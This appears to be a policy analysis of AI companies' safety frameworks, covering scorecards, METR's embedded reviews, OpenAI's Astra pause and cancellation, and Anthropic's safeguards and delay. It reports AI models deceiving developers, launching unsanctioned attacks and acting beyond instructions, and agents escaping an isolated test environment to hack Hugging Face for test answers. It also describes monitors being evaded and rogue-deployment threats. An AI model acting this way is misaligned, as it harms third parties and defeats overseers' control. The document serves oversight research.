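Some of those practices come from companies that did badly overall. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored only 10%, but it was one of the few to say how often it would test its models, which is every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Cohere was the best at ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Amazon describes its security in nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses, whereas xAI says only that its security standards are "appropriate". Much of what the typical framework lacks is therefore neither secret nor especially hard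 to write.

The 54% probably slightly overestimates what one company could achieve. Scoring involves judgement, and always taking the highest of twelve scores favours those where the scorers were most generous. A practice may also suit one company better than another. Amazon runs a huge cloud computing business, so it can describe its own encryption more easily than a start-up that rents its computers.

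Every company scored 10% or less on having a way to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet, which was among the lowest marks. Collman and colleagues compared this gap to undetected mines. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. The median score for measures to keep a model from escaping human control was 6%.

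Governance was also weak, although it requires no new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of managing risk. No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest for promising to stop development if safeguards fell short, but each got only 50%, and xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

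SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, from the UAE, write its framework, and G42 came third. The researchers disclose that help, and readers can check G42's scores against the published explanations. The scores are also going out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its RSP, which it has since replaced.

Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, asked the narrower question of what version 2 of OpenAI's framework obliges OpenAI to do. They separated what OpenAI must do from what it is only requested, encouraged or allowed to do. They described the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and concluded that OpenAI does not have to test for anything and is requested to test for only a small minority of AI risks. The framework guarantees no staff, time or independence for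 the tests. The chief executive can release a dangerous model without anyone else's agreement, and the board committee's check on that decision is also only requested.

This result and OpenAI's second place in SaferAI's ranking can both be right, although they seem to conflict. SaferAI gives partial credit for describing a good practice in detail, even if the company doesn't firmly commit to it. Coggins and colleagues ask whether OpenAI could skip the practice and still claim to have followed its framework.

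Coggins and colleagues read the framework strictly, and one of their claims is doubtful. They write that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm, and give the example of o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI rated Medium for persuasion. But OpenAI released o1 under the 2023 version of the framework, and version 2 has no Medium level. OpenAI can also take precautions that the framework doesn't guarantee. It tested GPT-6 Astra in all three of its tracked categories and restricted its own staff's use of the model before release. If Coggins and colleagues are right, though, OpenAI could have done much less without breaking any rule.

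The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern frameworks. The institute is a non-profit that has campaigned for more caution in AI development, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For frameworks alone, the highest grade was a B− and two companies got Fs. The worst results were for "existential safety", where no company got more than a D+ and six of the nine failed.

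The institute's panel gave the best framework a B−, which sounds respectable, while SaferAI's highest score was 34%, which sounds like a bad failure. The documents are unlikely to have improved that much between the two assessments, because the institute's reviewers also found that four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). More likely, SaferAI measured the companies against an ideal and the institute's panel graded more generously.

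The rankings can change with the method too. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's text was more explicit about how a disaster could happen and Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. The Future of Life Institute, which also looks at other safety work, ranks Google DeepMind higher. An older scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A customer or legislator who sees only one of these rankings could easily give it too much weight.

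A score for a document can also be badly misleading about the company, because a careless company will score high if its framework is well written, while a careful one will score low if its framework is short and vague. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety document its framework had led people to expect. They checked only whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn marks for setting a capability threshold too high for a dangerous model ever to reach, or for hiring outside auditors who know too little to find anything.

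For this reason eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the institute's scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. A high score could even add to false assurance if people mistake it for the result of an inspection. A framework's text does show whether outsiders could catch a company breaking its word. For example, a company that promises to test "as appropriate" rather than every three months can almost never be late.

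### Whether nuclear power and aviation are a fair comparison

Stelling and colleagues knew that their standard was higher than any AI company's current practice. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect frameworks to give the same kind of assurance that other dangerous industries give.

OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, more than any air accident has killed. If a company says it is guarding against such harms, outsiders can reasonably ask it to take the precautions that airlines and power stations take. Those industries also learned much of what they know from accidents. An AI disaster might be too large or too hard to reverse for companies to learn that way, so AI companies have more reason to plan in advance.

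Engineers in those industries, however, have far better information. Airlines fly millions of flights, so an engineer can estimate how often a part will fail. Nobody has comparable records of AI models helping people to make weapons, so a company that put a precise number on that risk would be guessing. The older industries also had decades to develop their methods, and regulators made many of those methods mandatory. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field.

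Nuclear operators also show much of their safety work to a regulator rather than the public. SaferAI graded only the public frameworks, so it may have marked companies down for not publishing work they do. The researchers reply that the practices on their list are ones companies should publish, since outsiders cannot hold a company to a plan they haven't seen.

The comparison seems fair for governance. Any large company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors, and the twelve companies' best practices combined would already score 75%. It also seems fair to ask how much risk a company will accept, because the company chooses that level rather than measuring it. The comparison is less fair for risk analysis, where the best practices combined would reach only 39%, and a low score partly reflects that nobody yet knows how to do the work. The 18% median therefore doesn't mean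 that companies do 18% of what they could.

### What reviewers found when companies let them in

Most of the published reviews based on inside access come from METR, the non-profit whose staff helped to shape the first frameworks. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and should not be considered audits. Since late 2025, its reviews have come much closer to audits.

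METR does not take money from AI companies for these reviews. It relies on donations, and its *Updates* list commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR acknowledges that AI companies give it free use of their models, along with the access it needs.

The first of these reviews, in October 2025, examined a report presented as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its RSP. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared drafts with METR both with and without the passages it planned to remove, and METR agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For METR's *Review of the Anthropic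 Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again shared an unredacted report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

METR was much less satisfied with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR, which had also seen non-public material, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. This criticism of the argument doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

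When METR (2026) announced that review in May, it published two versions, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Anthropic therefore seems to have been willing to revise its case after outsiders read it. A score for the RSP's text could not have prompted such revisions, because the weakness was in the reasoning about particular models, not in the RSP.

The next Risk Report came out in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Of all these findings, this one comes closest to a check on compliance, because a framework works only if the company notices when a model reaches a threshold.

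METR had also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

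The public sentence was more reassuring than what Anthropic wrote in private, though nothing in it was false. This is a small example of how false assurance can arise. It also shows why outside reviewers are useful, since outsiders know about the difference only because METR had read both versions. They learned of it roughly three months after the public report appeared, which is a long time when a company may release several models a year.

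Anthropic's policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review, but the trust had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of that report under its own arrangements with Anthropic. Its reviews covered the sections on automated research and misaligned models, and METR lists no review of the section on biological weapons. If the trust used its power, Anthropic would no longer be the only one deciding which outsiders read which sections.

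For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how their staff used them. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes the terms. METR could read the models' written reasoning, and it gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence to let METR publish, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions.

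The main conclusion, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without people knowing. This danger exists before a company releases anything, but OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards against misuse of a High model only before outsiders get access to it. METR was studying how dangerous the situation was, not whether each company had kept the promises in its framework, so the report is only indirect evidence about compliance.

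Some of METR's most concrete findings came from very small projects. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. A framework can get full marks for requiring a company to monitor its agents even if the monitors are easy to evade.

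### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whatever other companies did.

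Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can make it remove sensitive information.

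METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic was already under way by then. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

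The public cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had a right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

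Anthropic's reason is fair, because a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research could make the race faster. But readers get METR's verdict and have to take much of the evidence on trust. That is still better than having only Anthropic's word, provided METR is independent.

Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that when Anthropic announced this arrangement, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better. There are no agreed standards yet for this kind of evaluation.

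OpenAI followed on 16 November and signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, among them that OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against their developers, and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

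Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is stricter for conversations, where Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can report a refusal to confirm, but these terms probably still give whistleblowers little encouragement.

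Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. He also points out that these agreements give the evaluators less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September.

### Whether such evaluators can be independent

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thinks embedded evaluators will fail without a law behind them. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors can do their job only because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose enormous fines. Evaluators at an AI company have no such backing.

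Karpf also worries about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will have to come from people with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before its collapse in 2001.

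Karpf draws on *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which gives more detail about METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those people. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It turns down cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would be expensive to buy. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, but considers the social ties a more serious problem.

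The best reply is that the public would know less without embedded evaluators. If METR left Anthropic tomorrow, no government supervisor would take its place. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders used to test a model only when it was nearly ready for release, which is too late for some of the worst dangers. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so much earlier in its development, so a test of the final version could not have prevented it. A lot also depends on a company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders cannot see. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is an embedded evaluator itself, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

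METR's record is also some evidence that it wants to do more than please Anthropic. It published its most critical review of the company in May, four months before Karpf wrote. In November it suggested that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold without recognising it, and told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. But there is no sign that any of these findings stopped a launch or lost Anthropic a large amount of money, so they don't tell us much about how METR would behave, or how Anthropic would treat it, if a finding did.

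Arthur Andersen is an awkward example for Karpf because American law required Enron to have its accounts audited, which gave Andersen the legal backing that METR lacks. Things went wrong partly because Enron was paying Andersen a great deal of money. Judged by who pays, METR looks better than Andersen did, and Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks worse than METR's. A law that forced companies to hire evaluators but let them choose and pay their own could repeat the problem.

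Karpf is nevertheless right about the weakness of voluntary access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back next year has a reason to soften this year's report, even if nobody mentions it. A law could remove that reason by giving evaluators a right of access, and common or public funding would address the question of who pays them.

Such a law would still have to specify what happens after a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public reports. It warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. METR has good access at Anthropic, and its resources are growing, though six people is not many for a company of Anthropic's size. But METR can only publish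 its findings, and neither it nor anyone who evaluates OpenAI can stop a release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain because there is still little evidence of how well they work in practice. It came out in February, before most of METR's reviews. In those reviews, METR has mainly assessed how dangerous the models are and whether a company's account of the danger is sound. Judging whether a framework is effective would also require finding out what the company did differently because of it.

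## Cases in which a framework changed a company's decision

Four decisions come closest to showing that a framework made a company act differently. Anthropic added protections against weapons-related misuse in May 2025. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026 and cancelled a later version of the model in September. In November Anthropic delayed a large training run. A framework deserves credit for a decision if it called for that step in advance and the company probably would not have taken it otherwise. Outsiders can check the first condition by reading the framework but can only guess about the second.

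### Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with its model Claude Opus 4. The misuse part of ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

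Anthropic did not know whether its models had crossed the threshold. It wrote that by February 2026 its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would be much help to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In cases like this, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

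Anthropic had already written down what a model at the threshold would need, and it acted when it could no longer rule out that its model had reached the threshold. This is probably the best thing about the case, because companies can nearly always find some uncertainty in their test results, and a company that wanted to avoid the work could have used it as a reason to wait. Unfortunately, the same uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act too.

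Anthropic says that the RSP gave it a reason to develop stronger safeguards, and that it made its classifiers more sophisticated and accurate to comply. It might have built some kind of filter anyway, because a company whose model helped with a biological attack would be in serious trouble. The RSP more likely affected when Anthropic introduced the filters and how good they were.

Anthropic describes the costs of ASL-3 as "reasonable" but doesn't give a figure. Low costs would be good news about the safeguards, but they would also make this a fairly easy test of the framework, because a company that keeps an inexpensive promise may still abandon an expensive one. Anthropic expected the higher levels to be much harder to meet. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic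 gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy before its models reached those levels.

The RSP may also have influenced other companies' practices, as well as their frameworks. Anthropic says some of them now have classifiers similar to its own for biological weapons, and it thinks the RSP helped shape some early laws. In June 2025, about a month after Anthropic turned on ASL-3, OpenAI's models were approaching its High threshold for biology. OpenAI says it responded by setting out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security.

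The timing fits Anthropic's idea of a race to the top, but it also fits the simpler explanation that both companies' models were getting better at biology at about the same speed. In that case, OpenAI may have acted because of its own threshold rather than Anthropic's example, and OpenAI's framework would deserve some of the credit. OpenAI has remained cautious, treating GPT-6 Astra as High in biology while acknowledging in the system card that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

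### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra in August 2026 are a harder test, because the framework required more. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced the pause the next day. It had written the threshold in April 2025, so it did not invent the threshold to suit this model.

The Hugging Face incident complicates the case because OpenAI was already tightening security in response to it when the Astra results came in. Readers can separate most of the steps OpenAI took that month by using its 18 August post, its 1 September announcement and the system card, though people often treat them all as a single pause.

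| What OpenAI did | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| Monitored all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools | Hugging Face incident |
| Extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools | Possible Critical rating |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating |
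| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers | Critical rating |

The two-week training pause is therefore poor evidence for the framework, although it is the easiest step to turn into a headline. The extra monitoring, the paused work on Astra and the limits at release are better evidence. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of Astra and at first let fewer people inside the company use it.

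OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, though it hasn't published a total cost. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. Astra's monitors also sometimes pause or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

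People who think the framework worked can point out that OpenAI acted before it was sure and before any customer had the model. OpenAI also chose the more burdensome rating, although it could have cited Irregular's tests, in which no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded, as grounds for rating Astra High. It accepted that it needed safeguards during development as well as at release, and gave the framework as the reason in the system card.

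A less flattering reading is also possible, that the framework held the model back for only 27 days, from the first public notice to the release. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating just two days before the model went on sale. In those 27 days, the company wrote new security rules, moved work to systems that met them, tested its protections and decided that they were good enough.

OpenAI also did less than a strict reader of the framework might have expected. Version 2 required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI stopped only the work that broke its new rules, and it restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it confirmed the rating. It could argue that the August rules specified the required safeguards, or that the halt applied only to a model it had definitely rated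 Critical. Version 2 doesn't clearly rule out either argument. It also doesn't require OpenAI to publish the safeguards it specifies or to get anyone else's approval for them.

Later evidence raised doubts about some of the tests OpenAI relied on. One gave models a chance to cheat on very hard hacking tasks by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. In another, an automatic reviewer refused to allow an action, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

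On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations "at a higher rate" than earlier OpenAI models (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

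These results suggest that OpenAI learned less from its clean scores than it had hoped, though they don't strictly contradict those scores, since the two organisations tested different situations. OpenAI had already become more cautious about the scores. On 9 September, six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. The card also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and monitoring that reasoning is one of the main safeguards.

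Political pressure may also explain OpenAI's caution. In early August, Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies that the Senate would act if they did not slow down. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its slowdown little more than a week later, on 18 August. The threat may have affected what OpenAI announced and how long it waited to resume some of its training. Political pressure is a poor explanation for the first notice, however, because OpenAI published that on 7 August, apparently a few days before the threat.

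The framework therefore probably caused the pause on Astra work and some of the controls that followed. Its effect on the length of the delay is much less clear. A 27-day delay does not by itself mean the framework failed, because the framework is meant to hold a model back until protections exist, and engineers can build some protections quickly. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the protections were ready or the company had waited as long as it was willing to.

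### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

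This was more drastic than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a finished product it had meant to sell. It did so the day before its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But the loss was limited, since OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have come out.

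The Preparedness Framework does not seem to have required the cancellation. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, such as finding unknown security flaws, but GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was how it behaved. No tracked category covers deception, and Jain attributed the decision to the model's results on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

Version 2 does have some rules about behaviour, which apply to any model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked category. GPT-6.1 Astra almost certainly did, since its predecessor was Critical. OpenAI has to consider how such a model might cause severe harm by itself. If tests show that the model tends to undermine its safeguards, for example by deceiving people, OpenAI's case for those safeguards must still be sound.

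OpenAI could have met these rules without cancelling anything. The framework gives several examples of arguments that a company might make for the safety of a misaligned model. One is that the model has good values and shows very few signs of deception, which would have been hard to claim for GPT-6.1 Astra. Others are that people and other AI systems watch the model closely enough to stop it, or that it lacks the access it would need to do harm. OpenAI doesn't present these as a list of requirements. If it had been determined to release the model, it could have added monitors, restricted the model's permissions and declared the risk sufficiently small.

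The framework may still have had an indirect effect. When OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August, it introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely inside the company. The system card describes these tests as part of the internal safeguards the framework called for. The tests may have helped OpenAI find the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, or at least made it normal for the company to stop a model over a bad alignment result.

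By then OpenAI's standards had gone beyond its published framework. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI argued that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing as part of the process for using models inside the company. Someone who had read only version 2 could not have predicted that GPT-6.1 Astra would fail, because version 2 does not contain the standard it failed. Management seems to have made the decision mostly at its own discretion, perhaps helped by procedures that the framework had prompted.

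Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right decision and deserves a fair bit of credit, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. The company has strong financial reasons to sell the best model on the market, and its rivals have strong reasons to take advantage if it holds back. Some people suspect that announcements like this are just meant to make a product sound powerful. Jackson answers that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, and that OpenAI must have noticed this before making its announcement.

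A reader replied to Jackson that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. But a company can still hold back its own model if a government also has the power to block it. Jackson is worried about the next case, when more sales may be at stake or the managers may be less careful. A good voluntary decision now is weak evidence of what the company will do then.

### Anthropic's training delay

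On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue.

Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, rather than as required by the RSP, and as a first move towards principles he would like to see in American law. Anthropic had also removed its commitment to pause from the RSP nine months earlier. The delay is therefore hard to count as a success for the framework. If anything, it shows that a frontier developer will sometimes slow down without being required to.

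The delay may have very little effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The postponement can be much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues, and the run can presumably use what the researchers learn in the meantime.

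Another Anthropic step might do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI was speeding up its own development, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

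These figures are very uncertain, and Lifland may be harder to impress than most people because he would like companies to pause AI research much more widely. The figures also measure only time. The delay could be worth far more than two or three days if, by January, Anthropic has used the six weeks to stop someone from stealing the new model or to fix a flaw in how it trains the model.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse improve. This looks more like the RSP's original idea of holding back a model until its safeguards are strong enough, but it too appears among the voluntary steps.

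### What outsiders cannot see

Most of the information about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. They have an incentive to announce a pause, but not to announce that a worrying model got a lower rating than it deserved. They also describe what they gave up in ways that nobody can check. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to act on its mission. That may well be true, but without figures an outsider can't tell how much it gave up, or whether the RSP had anything to do with it.

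Public cases could also understate the effect of frameworks. A product team might drop a risky feature early because it knows the safety staff would object, and nobody outside the company would hear about it. Routine effects like this could matter more than the occasional high-profile pause.

Nobody can observe what these companies would have done without a framework, but in both the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the training delay, a company held back a model when its framework did not clearly require it. That makes it more likely that Anthropic and OpenAI would have taken some of the earlier precautions anyway. However, both companies had worked under frameworks for almost three years by then. The staff who test their models, and the habit of stopping when a test goes badly, may exist partly because of the frameworks.

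Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. In its framework, OpenAI promises to record the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations. An outsider with access to those records could work out how often the group asked for more safeguards, how often management agreed, and how long this delayed launches. The outside assessors now at OpenAI arrived after it had made both Astra decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* assigns them to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is different from investigating why OpenAI held back a model.

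## Cases in which a framework failed, was not followed or was rewritten

A framework can fail to cover the danger that arises, or the company can break or rewrite it. These failures support different objections. A gap in coverage is mainly evidence of false assurance, since outsiders think they have protection that they lack. When a company breaks its framework, that suggests voluntary rules need someone to enforce them. Rewriting a framework does the most harm to people who relied on the old version, possibly including legislators who thought they could delay a law.

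### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. It meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but they got out and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. It later said that one of the models was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the models had also used four accounts at other online services.

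Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, as Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, but it could have been much worse if the target had been a hospital or a power grid.

*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on the test, shared information on a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Copies of the prototype made up 95% of the agents.

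OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the break-in on 11 July. In late May one team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and on 5 July a fault in the message board set off a security investigation. After the break-in, OpenAI took about a week to work out what had happened. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, likewise reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

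OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote much the same on his blog. The company monitored the models its staff used and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, because it thought those were the riskiest, but not every test in which a model could use tools.

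OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not prevent any of this, partly because it bases safeguards on the threshold a model has reached, and OpenAI has to test a model to learn which threshold that is. These models did their damage during that testing. To see the most they could do, OpenAI had also weakened their refusals and switched off the filters it uses for customers. That is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it leaves a model with few safeguards when it is trying hardest to attack something.

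The framework also focuses on later stages. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, and most safeguards for that level apply before release or before large-scale use inside the company. A test does not clearly count as either. OpenAI presumably thought its isolated environment met the rule on security during development, and it had not given the prototype the Critical rating that would have required more.

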